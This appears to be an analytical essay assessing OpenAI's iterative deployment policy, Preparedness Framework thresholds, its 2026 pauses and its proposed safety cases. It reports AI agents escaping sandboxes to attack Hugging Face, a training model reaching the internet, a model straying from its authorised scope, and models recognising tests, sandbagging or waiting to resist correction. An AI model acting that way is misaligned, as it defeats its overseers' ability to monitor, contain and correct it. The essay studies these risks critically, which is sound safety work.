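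In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He wanted governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce safety standards that every developer would have to meet before continuing. Until then, he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, and he said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. This position is more demanding than the July statement because it implies that one company can slow down by itself, at least for a while.

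He also explained why OpenAI keeps going. He believes that automating AI research is the only way for it to remain at the frontier, and that the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is the need to defend against other people's AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called the defense argument circular, since it answers powerful AI with more powerful AI. A single company may well need a strong model to find the flaws that somebody else's model could exploit, so for one company the argument isn't quite circular. But when every company reasons this way, each company's defensive model gives the others a reason to build a stronger one.

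Others doubted that the calls would lead to anything. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". New York State Assembly member Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Pachocki wants outside auditors to enforce his safety standards, so OpenAI could make his proposal more credible by supporting such laws.

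In these statements, OpenAI and its staff concede a good deal about premise 6. In 2023 OpenAI treated an unsafe race as something that might happen later, and by 2026 its own staff were describing one already under way. This doesn't prove that releasing products caused the race. Competition with China would exist without ChatGPT, and OpenAI's AI agents, which now do 3.1 days of work for every day its human researchers do, speed up its research whether or not it releases anything.

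The more serious problem is that iterative deployment assumes a developer can act on what it learns. If a company learns from one model that it needs another year to make the next one safe, but competition allows it only a few weeks, the lesson is much less useful, and the release has still given its rivals a reason to hurry. Altman and Brockman's November proposal for shared limits on superintelligence would help only if the other leading developers accepted them.

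## Conditions for holding a model back

A developer that learns from one release that the next model is too dangerous still has to decide not to release it. That decision is easier if the developer has set conditions for holding a model back in advance, because by the time a model is ready, staff have spent months on it and a rival may be about to launch something similar. OpenAI has been writing down such conditions since 2023, and in 2026 it had to apply them.

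### The balance that "could shift"

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment "could shift", and that it would significantly change its plans if that happened. Soares read a draft, told Altman that the sentence was too vague for him to quite understand, and asked him to clarify it. Altman added the words "around continuous deployment", which clarified what plans might change but not when or how. One reader of Soares's *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* took the sentence to mean that OpenAI was ready to stop releasing models and reassess if things went badly. OpenAI could also have kept its word by releasing models to fewer people, or a little later.

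The clause doesn't specify what to measure, how bad the result has to be, who decides or what happens next, and OpenAI would need to know all of these to apply it. Applying it also means comparing effects that become noticeable at different times. The benefits of a chatbot are visible every day, but an unsafe race builds up over years and mostly outside the company, so a developer that waits to see the balance shift will probably notice too late.

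Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, compared the statement to ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists want, as responsibly as possible, once climate change becomes a real threat. An environmentalist might well be pleased to hear this, but a company gives up very little now by promising to be careful later, and it usually decides when "later" has arrived.

In the same 2023 statement, OpenAI called for public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, decide that a model is safe to release, or withdraw one already in use. It also said that developers should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that independent review before training might become important. Standards that covered training as well as release would have been relevant in 2026, when OpenAI's most serious incident involved a model it had not released.

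In March 2025, OpenAI listed restricted options for using a model, ranging from testing it in secure settings to releasing only its outputs. It introduced the list by saying that it would work hard to reduce the risks so that people could still have the benefits. Every option keeps the model in some kind of use. OpenAI presumably assumed that it could also choose not to use a model at all, but it did not say so, or say what level of risk it would find unacceptable.

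Mowshowitz thinks a developer can responsibly be far more aggressive with closed iterative deployment than with open iterative deployment, because it has much better ways to respond if something goes wrong. The restricted options on OpenAI's list have the same advantage, but the company learns less about misuse from them because trusted users are the people it worries about least.

### The Preparedness Framework of 2023

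OpenAI gave more definite answers in December 2023, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2023) argued that a developer needs to determine scientifically, and ahead of time, when it is safe to proceed. The framework tracked four areas of risk, each with four levels from low to critical: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to survive and copy itself without much help and to do AI research. In persuasion, for instance, a medium model was about as convincing as a typical newspaper opinion piece, and a critical one could get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

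OpenAI planned to score each model twice, with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below in every area, and could continue developing it only if that score was high or below.

A model that could help anyone with an introductory biology course make a biological weapon would score high without safeguards. OpenAI could release it if training it to refuse such requests, or restricting it to trusted customers, brought the score down to medium. If a model still scored critical with safeguards, OpenAI would have to stop making it more capable, whether or not the company meant to sell it. Work to make the model safer could continue.

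OpenAI admitted that its levels were speculative and described pausing as a last resort. Even so, the 2023 rules settled most of what the clause about a shifting balance had left open.

### The version of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version and dropped the low and medium levels, which had played little part in practice. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

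The last criterion matters most for iterative deployment, which works when a developer can correct its mistakes (premise 5). The Framework is for mistakes that OpenAI doesn't expect to be able to correct. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that past deployments are an important source of information about existing risks, but that new risks of severe harm may require significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

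The criteria also leave out a good deal, such as the gradual, hard-to-measure harm a flattering chatbot does by worsening people's judgement. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Framework and now handles it through its usage policies. It placed some other dangers in research categories, which have no High or Critical levels. These dangers include sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that supervise the model.

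Three areas have thresholds:

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
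| AI self-improvement | Is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Does AI research fully automatically, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before releasing it. In cybersecurity, it also needs safeguards against misalignment before its own staff use the model on a large scale. If a model reaches High in self-improvement, OpenAI needs only better security, such as protection against theft. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

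OpenAI did not specify those safeguards in 2025. It wrote that it had no Critical models and expected to update the Framework before it had any.

The 2025 revision was stricter in some places and looser in others. In 2023, a model could reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting flaws across all software projects. In 2025, doing so across "many" well-defended critical systems was enough, so OpenAI would have to act sooner. In biology, a model was Critical in 2023 if it enabled anyone to make a known threat, but the 2025 definition of Critical has no equivalent.

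OpenAI also changed how it judges safeguards. In 2023 it planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place, an approach it later called flawed. A model that refuses to answer the test questions scores badly even if an attacker could easily get past the refusals. OpenAI now assesses capability first and then examines each safeguard separately. This is more sensible, but it replaced a score with the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which could let OpenAI accept missing one attack in ten or one in ten thousand. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the new version clearly better than the old one, but didn't consider it much of a commitment because OpenAI had not said how sure it needs to be that its safeguards work.

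### Who decides

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision on whether to release a model. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive appoints its members, can reject its advice and can act without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review his decisions, and the board can reverse them.

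An advisory group that the chief executive appoints is not a strong check on him. The committee is a better check and has twice asked for delays, but it can act only on what it knows. In 2023 OpenAI promised to send the board a monthly report on preparedness without being asked. In 2025 it dropped the monthly report and instead promised the committee "visibility into processes" and the right to require reports.

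OpenAI also gave less priority to safety drills, which the 2023 version recommended at least once a year. The drills were meant to give people practice in responding to a fast-moving emergency despite commercial pressure and company habits. In late June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, staff traced an alert to the test that the agents were taking but advised that the test could continue. Nobody can know whether a drill would have changed their advice, but the drills were meant to prepare people for this kind of decision.

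Under the first Framework, a Preparedness team did the testing and wrote the reports. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

### The clause about rivals

OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

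The case for relaxing safeguards when a rival's are weaker is fairly strong for misuse. Suppose a rival's model helps 40 per cent of the criminals who try to misuse it, and OpenAI's helps 1 per cent. Most criminals will use the rival's model, so OpenAI's strictness prevents little crime and annoys many honest customers. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards until its model helped 10 per cent, it would still be far more protective than the rival, and total crime might hardly change. If the rival later tightened its safeguards, OpenAI would have to tighten its own again to stay ahead.

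The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment. If a rival's model escapes from its developer, an escape by OpenAI's model is no less harmful, because it adds a second escaped model for the world to deal with. The clause does not distinguish between the two cases. It does require that the overall risk not rise meaningfully, and that condition, applied honestly, ought to rule out weaker safeguards against misalignment.

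The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's minimum safety standards. If every company promises only to be somewhat safer than the worst, they can all lower their standards without breaking that promise whenever the worst one lowers its own.

### The burden of proof

Brundage's objection to the March 2025 post was mainly about who bears the burden of proof when the risks of a release are uncertain. He wrote on X, as Nolan reported, that the passage on GPT-2 seemed to treat concerns as alarmist and to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone acted on them, and "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Trager similarly thought that OpenAI was offering possible justifications for future actions that might not meet its past safety standards, and that it had not shown the new standards to be better.

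OpenAI didn't state such a rule in the post, and it wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But Brundage was right about what the GPT-2 passage implies. If caution about GPT-2 looks excessive only because nothing bad happened, any precaution that works will look excessive too.

How much evidence a developer needs before releasing a model depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a dangerous model were as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer should release any model it thinks is probably safe. If releasing a dangerous model were 100 times worse, it should release only if it puts the chance of danger below about 1 per cent. GPT-2's likely harms were spam and fake reviews, so it was reasonable to put much of the burden of proof on the people urging caution. For a model that might help someone start an epidemic, a lack of evidence of danger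 is not nearly enough to justify release.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework treats the result of any one capability test as a minimum, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. OpenAI will also start work on safeguards if a model seems likely to cross a capability threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment only if developers use it partly to figure out when to stop. A developer can learn a lot from each release without considering when to stop, because most of what it learns is about how to improve the next product. One way to judge when to stop is to track how long it takes to make each new model safe. If that work took one month for one model, two for the next and four for the one after, the following model will probably need eight. If a new model is ready every six months, that model will not be safe in time, and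 the developer can see before training it that the schedule has to change.

### What OpenAI held back in 2026

OpenAI held back models or training four times between August and November 2026, for different reasons.

| What OpenAI held back | What prompted it | Type of trigger | Position in mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August | Evidence of Critical ability in cybersecurity | Stated threshold | Released from 3 September, with limits on cyber use |
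| Some reinforcement learning, in August | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Incident and threshold | Resumed |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, from 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Incident | Resumed on 1 October |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests of the model's behaviour | Test result | Still held back |

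On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of tests and expert advice, and it tightened security around Astra without waiting for certainty. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first time the company had put any model at that level. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

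OpenAI began to release Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get its full cybersecurity abilities. Customers got the model's other abilities. OpenAI thus used constrained deployment and trusted users, two of the options it had listed in March 2025.

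OpenAI's response to Astra is the best evidence that a stated condition can work. OpenAI had written the threshold more than a year earlier, its tests suggested that a model had crossed it, and it acted before Astra was known to have harmed anyone. But the Framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for Critical models, and in the week after the first warning, Astra-class models still used about two fifths of the computing power they had used before. Some of that may have gone to safety work, which the Framework's 2023 version explicitly allowed, so the figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its rule, but it suggests that work on these models did not fully halt.

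OpenAI also had to work out what a Critical model requires while one was waiting for release. In 2025 it had expected to update the Framework before it reached this point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. OpenAI rated Astra under the existing Framework and described the necessary safeguards in its announcement. It does not appear to have published a new version by mid-November, so the April 2025 text is probably still current.

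OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. It covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control.

OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also commits to recording the foreseeable conditions that might invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. If published, that record would come close to what Soares asked for in 2023. But OpenAI decides what is acceptable by an overall judgement, and it describes most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory.

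The decline in monitorability that OpenAI reported at the launch did not delay Astra. The 2025 Framework has no threshold for monitorability, although OpenAI proposed in November that the first of its shared capability limits focus on it.

**The August pause.** In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening its safeguards. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning for models it was about to deploy. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), it also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it improved its safeguards and prepared the new Framework. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, apparently before the new Framework was ready.

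It is hard to say how much each reason contributed. The threshold alone would have justified restrictions on Astra. The attack better explains the stricter isolation across all of OpenAI's research systems, since the agents responsible had mostly run on a different model.

On 20 September a model in training used a misconfiguration in OpenAI's network to get limited access to the internet and contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October, with the models disconnected from the internet.

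An incident triggered this pause, not a capability threshold. OpenAI's August rule requires staff to pause an activity after a severe alert. That could explain why OpenAI stopped the affected run, but stopping work on all its strongest models went well beyond the rule.

OpenAI later wrote that the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If the best models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 6 per cent in 11 days. That is a modest loss, though OpenAI could not have known in advance how long the pause would last. Anthropic delayed initial training of its new frontier models by six weeks, equivalent to about 27 per cent growth on the same assumption, and said that the decision was unrelated to any security incident.

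OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra, in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

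The model's behaviour in tests led to this decision, rather than a capability threshold or a reported incident. The Framework has no threshold for such behaviour. Its closest provision is a list of arguments OpenAI can use to show that a dangerous model is safe to release. One is that the model consistently follows instructions, which OpenAI could hardly have argued for GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI gave up a planned release because of its own test results, which is how careful iterative deployment should work. The decision counts against Brundage's fear that the company would keep shipping until someone produced overwhelming evidence of danger. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would do the same next time, because they don't know how bad the results were or what result would have been good enough.

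In two of the four cases, OpenAI acted at least partly because something had already gone wrong. A company that believes in learning from experience will always have some cases like that. It would be more worrying if the next Critical capability were in biology and OpenAI found out that its safeguards were inadequate only after something went wrong.

Thresholds also have a problem that better planning may not solve. To find out whether a model is dangerous enough to hold back, OpenAI has to measure the model's full ability, so the Framework calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons. The agents attacked Hugging Face during a test with reduced safeguards. A developer therefore needs its strongest containment during these tests, when it knows least about the model.

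### Safety cases

A threshold rule usually lets a developer continue until a test suggests that a model has crossed the threshold. Requiring a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Brundage wanted, because the developer must make a convincing argument that continuing is safe before it can do so.

In a Fortune interview published on 15 September 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, Altman said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case that people can control and monitor it and that it is aligned with their intentions. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

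The proposal has no capability threshold of its own, since it would apply to every such run. OpenAI published it during the September pause, but Altman's interview came before the incident that caused the pause, so the idea cannot have come from that incident. The Hugging Face attack probably contributed more, since Altman called it OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call.

OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An aircraft engineer can calculate how much load a wing will bear, but OpenAI expects each new level of capability to bring complexity it cannot fully foresee. A safety case for the next model therefore has to rely on evidence from an earlier model that may behave differently. OpenAI's draft guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation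 of misalignment incidents.

The 2025 Framework already contained a rough outline of a safety case for a dangerous model that might be misaligned. OpenAI had to show that at least one of five claims dealt with each known route to severe harm:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It has good values and applies them in new situations.
- It follows instructions that rule the harm out.
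- People and monitoring systems would detect and stop the harm.
- The system around the model gives it no means of causing the harm.

The outline required only one claim per route, which fits poorly with OpenAI's commitment to defense in depth. If OpenAI had written such a case for the July test, it would probably have relied on the last claim, because it had put the agents in sandboxes. The case would have looked convincing until the agents got out. The outline also covers only routes that OpenAI knows about, and OpenAI probably didn't know that hundreds of agents could cooperate through a shared internal service.

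A better safety case needs evidence from attempts to prove it wrong. In the Framework, OpenAI suggested "canary" tests, in which a model attacks a deliberately weaker version of the real security controls. If the model can't defeat the weak version, the real one is probably safe for now. If it can, OpenAI gets a warning before a real escape. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to reach the internet from inside its research systems. This is a good test of the sandbox if the models try as hard as they can, since a model that deliberately held back would make the sandbox look stronger than it is.

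OpenAI also needs to be able to stop quickly if a safety case turns out to be wrong. The Insider describes a system called Control Room, which gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it must get permission from Control Room, which denies it if staff or an automatic monitor has stopped the job. Output ends within 35 seconds of the decision to intervene. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, all requests to the models stop until it is working again. By November the system covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest within days.

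OpenAI now requires an approved safety justification before running any job in which a model acts as an agent. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to the public. These rules give the company more chances to hold a model back than a single release decision would.

But OpenAI still approves its own safety cases, whereas in aviation the manufacturer makes the case and a regulator decides whether to accept it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee may review the company's conclusions, but under the published Framework the chief executive makes the final decision unless the board overrules him. Altman and Brockman's November proposal for shared capability thresholds left open how anyone would enforce them and what role governments would have.

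## Superhuman systems

OpenAI has so far deployed systems that people could pause, withdraw or retrain when something went wrong. That might not be possible with superintelligence. Premise 3 (lessons carry over to stronger systems) and premise 5 (mistakes are small enough to correct) are much harder to defend for a system that can outthink its supervisors. OpenAI has treated such systems as a separate problem since 2023.

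### Two policies in 2023

In May 2023, three months after *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* how the most powerful AI systems should be governed. They thought AI might exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and wrote that, given a possible existential risk, "we can't just be reactive". They suggested that leading developers might agree to limit annual growth in AI capability. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict deployment. They wrote that how to make a superintelligence safe was an open research question.

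In 2023, OpenAI had two policies. It would release ordinary systems and learn from what happened, but it wanted developers of superintelligence to accept limits and inspection beforehand. It did not want those rules to cover technology far below superintelligence. It didn't explain how anyone would recognise when to switch from the first policy to the second. A company that expects each model to be only slightly better than the last will be tempted to keep applying the policy for ordinary systems.

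OpenAI was franker about premise 3 in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. Its methods at the time relied on people judging a model's answers, and it wrote that people would not be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an AI about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use a great deal of computing power to scale up its work. To test its techniques, it would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether the techniques caught them. OpenAI gave the project four years but dissolved the team after ten months.

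In March 2025, OpenAI kept the central idea as the principle of methods that scale, writing that alignment methods must "improve rather than break" as AI becomes more intelligent. It sought ways to use computing power directly for alignment, for example by keeping the reward model strong compared with the model it trains, or by searching for a system's worst behaviour. It believed that developers could use increased intelligence to align superintelligence, but admitted that this was "not yet proven" and expected to gather the evidence by building more capable systems.

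In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that "obviously" nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them". This rule is sensible, but it conflicts with the usual argument for iterative deployment, which is that developers learn to control systems by deploying them. Under the rule, a developer would have to learn to control a superintelligence before deploying it, either from weaker systems or in the laboratory.

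### One chance to get it right

In 2023 OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker systems would minimise the situations in which it had one shot to get things right. After reading Altman's draft, Nate Soares replied that he did not think this would help with the one-shot problems he expected. He later wrote more bluntly that solving those problems would take much more than deploying weak systems, and that no leading developer was on track to acquire what was missing. He also suspected that OpenAI's argument was a rationalisation for continuing enjoyable work on capabilities.

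Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave their reasons at length in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They distinguish the time before an AI is able to overpower people from the time after. Engineers have to do all their testing before, but their solution has to work after. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but mostly cannot repair in flight. The argument has four steps:

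1. While a system is too weak to resist correction, its developers can fix any fault they find.
2. The most dangerous fault is a willingness to resist correction when resistance would succeed.
3. A weak system never has the chance to resist successfully, so its good behaviour may reflect good aims or mere weakness.
4. If the first system that does have the chance takes it, nobody can correct the fault.

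The argument depends on step 3. An employee who has never had access to a company's bank account has never stolen from it, but that is little evidence that they can be trusted with the password. Similarly, a developer could release twenty weak systems without a serious incident and learn very little about whether a stronger one would do harm if it had the opportunity.

The best reply is that losing control of an AI probably comes in degrees. A system might get out of its sandbox but be caught within minutes, or stay hidden for a week but be unable to survive a shutdown of the machines it runs on. OpenAI got its test badly wrong when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it had another chance because it could still stop them, even after they had taken control of a research cluster. If stronger systems also fail by degrees, developers will have several failures to learn from before one they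 cannot undo. This applies Christiano's argument about slightly worse versions to escape.

Developers can also test whether a weak model would copy itself or disable its monitor by giving it what looks like a real opportunity to do so. The model then faces the choice in step 3, but a bad choice does no harm. They can also train misaligned models on purpose, as OpenAI planned in 2023, to check whether their methods would detect the misalignment.

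Both replies are good but incomplete. The July agents were trying to find out how a test would score them and, as far as investigators could tell, were not trying to free themselves from OpenAI. A system that wanted to avoid correction would have a reason to wait until it was likely to succeed, so the natural rehearsals might stop just when they became most informative. A staged rehearsal works only if the model believes the opportunity is real.

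Soares also told Altman that he expected sharp changes unrelated to OpenAI's release policy. More frequent releases help somewhat by narrowing the gap between the last correctable system and the first uncorrectable one, but they do not eliminate the threshold between the two.

More than one company may also have to get its first uncorrectable system right. If four companies each have a 95 per cent chance of doing so, independently of one another, the chance that all four succeed is only about 81 per cent. OpenAI could therefore learn everything it can from iterative deployment and still be harmed by another company's mistake.

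### From weak systems to strong ones

Good behaviour in a weak system is evidence of how a strong one will behave only if the two are alike in relevant ways. Suppose a developer gives a model 300 opportunities to misbehave and it never does. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The developer can be roughly 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. But the calculation assumes that the next trial will be like the first 300. It doesn't apply if the next trial involves a different model, a more tempting opportunity, or a model that can distinguish a test from real work.

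Suppose a model recognises some share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in them. In the other tests, and in real use, it misbehaves at a rate *f*. The developer will see failures in tests at a rate of only (1 − *r*) × *f*. After 300 clean trials, that rate is probably below 1 per cent, but *f* could be as high as 1 per cent divided by (1 − *r*).

| Share of tests the model recognises | Highest rate of misbehaviour in real use consistent with 300 clean tests |
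|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100% |

In the last row, the 300 tests provide no useful evidence. More tests of the same kind would help only if there were enough that the model didn't recognise as tests.

Models recognise tests at least some of the time. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reported that the best models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. In the same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two reasoning models not to act covertly, and covert behaviour in tests fell from around 10 per cent of cases to well under 1 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert behaviour less likely. Some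 of the improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, and expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further.

A model that recognises a test may behave just as well outside it, so the test no longer shows that the model is safe, but the recognition doesn't show that it is dangerous. Test recognition also strengthens one argument for deployment, because real use is the only kind of trial in which a model would be right to think the situation is real. A developer can avoid much of the problem in the table by studying what its model does for actual customers. This works for ordinary faults, but nobody should run a real trial of whether a superintelligence will escape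 if given the chance.

Developers also have far too few trials to rule out a rare catastrophic failure. To be 95 per cent confident that a model's failure rate was below one in a million, a developer would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Even at that rate, a system that handled millions of consequential tasks a day would fail several times daily.

A stronger model may also have abilities that the weaker one lacked altogether. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) contains an unusual amount of relevant data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower score means better prediction. OpenAI measured log-perplexity on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

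The last column of the table converts the scores into the typical probability (a geometric average) that a model gave to the right token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI saw | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation | 37% |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Productive use of written reasoning | 40% |
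| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics | More than 45% |
| About 0.76 | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Not yet known | 50% to 51% |

Small, gradual improvements in prediction produce enormous changes in what the models can do. Pachocki stressed that it was not obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted it. Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. Premise 3 offers little reassurance about abilities that nobody is testing for.

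The steps have also become quicker. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.70 to 0.68 would have taken about 11 months at the old pace but would take less than seven weeks at the new one, and a single new model could easily skip the whole range.

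The acceleration may be partly a result of how OpenAI measured it, as Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, worries in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it used little data. Even if the true increase were threefold, developers would have much less time to study each step than they had two years ago.

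OpenAI's main reply to the objection is its search for methods that scale. If AI can help align AI, that help improves with each model, and people do not have to predict everything themselves. Pachocki still expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but he thinks it is unlikely to speed up that work enough to match the full potential acceleration in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. His view is considerably less optimistic than the hope of March 2025, and he is probably the person at OpenAI best placed to judge.

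### Danger before any release

A system that does AI research could have its greatest effect by helping to design its successor, even if no customer ever uses it. OpenAI's November 2025 rule was about deploying superintelligence. It doesn't clearly cover a company that builds a superintelligent system and uses it to develop the next model.

Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model, and each model helps it build the next in three quarters of the time. The next three generations take about 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 months, so the company completes four generations in about 16 months instead of 24. If it releases only the first to the public, outsiders will by then be adapting to a system three generations old. The company's own safety staff will also have less time with each new model, although a thorough investigation of one serious incident can take months.

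Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that Pachocki thinks AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of OpenAI's 2026 models, though he attributes the year's steep progress mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki worries that the same could happen in deep learning, where simple ideas have often gone unnoticed for years, and thinks a rapid series of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027.

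Others expect self-improvement to be slower. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress at the frontier, but argues that self-improvement, though real, does not lead to a fast takeoff. Simple arithmetic supports him. If AI makes 80 per cent of research ten times faster and the rest stays the same, research overall becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80 per cent instantly, research would be only five times faster, because the remaining fifth (waiting for large experiments to finish, for example) would take as long as before.

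In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses evidence from inside the companies to compare forecasts with AI's performance on real research tasks. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's AI could complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than predicted by both the best-known fast-takeoff forecast and extrapolations of METR's chart. Real work is messier than benchmarks, and he thinks the gap between them is widening.

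This is good evidence against the most extreme forecasts, though it covers only four months. It is weaker evidence against Pachocki's worry, because an AI might need only an hour to find a simple idea for improving pretraining. Slow growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete therefore doesn't rule out a sudden run of discoveries. The mathematical results followed a similar pattern, as the models had worked on open problems for a year before the answers came quickly.

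OpenAI can reply that its safety rules now cover research and internal use as well as release. In November 2025 it suggested that empirical safety research could help the field decide whether to slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement. But under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High level in self-improvement needs only better security, so the strictest rules would come late in the process.

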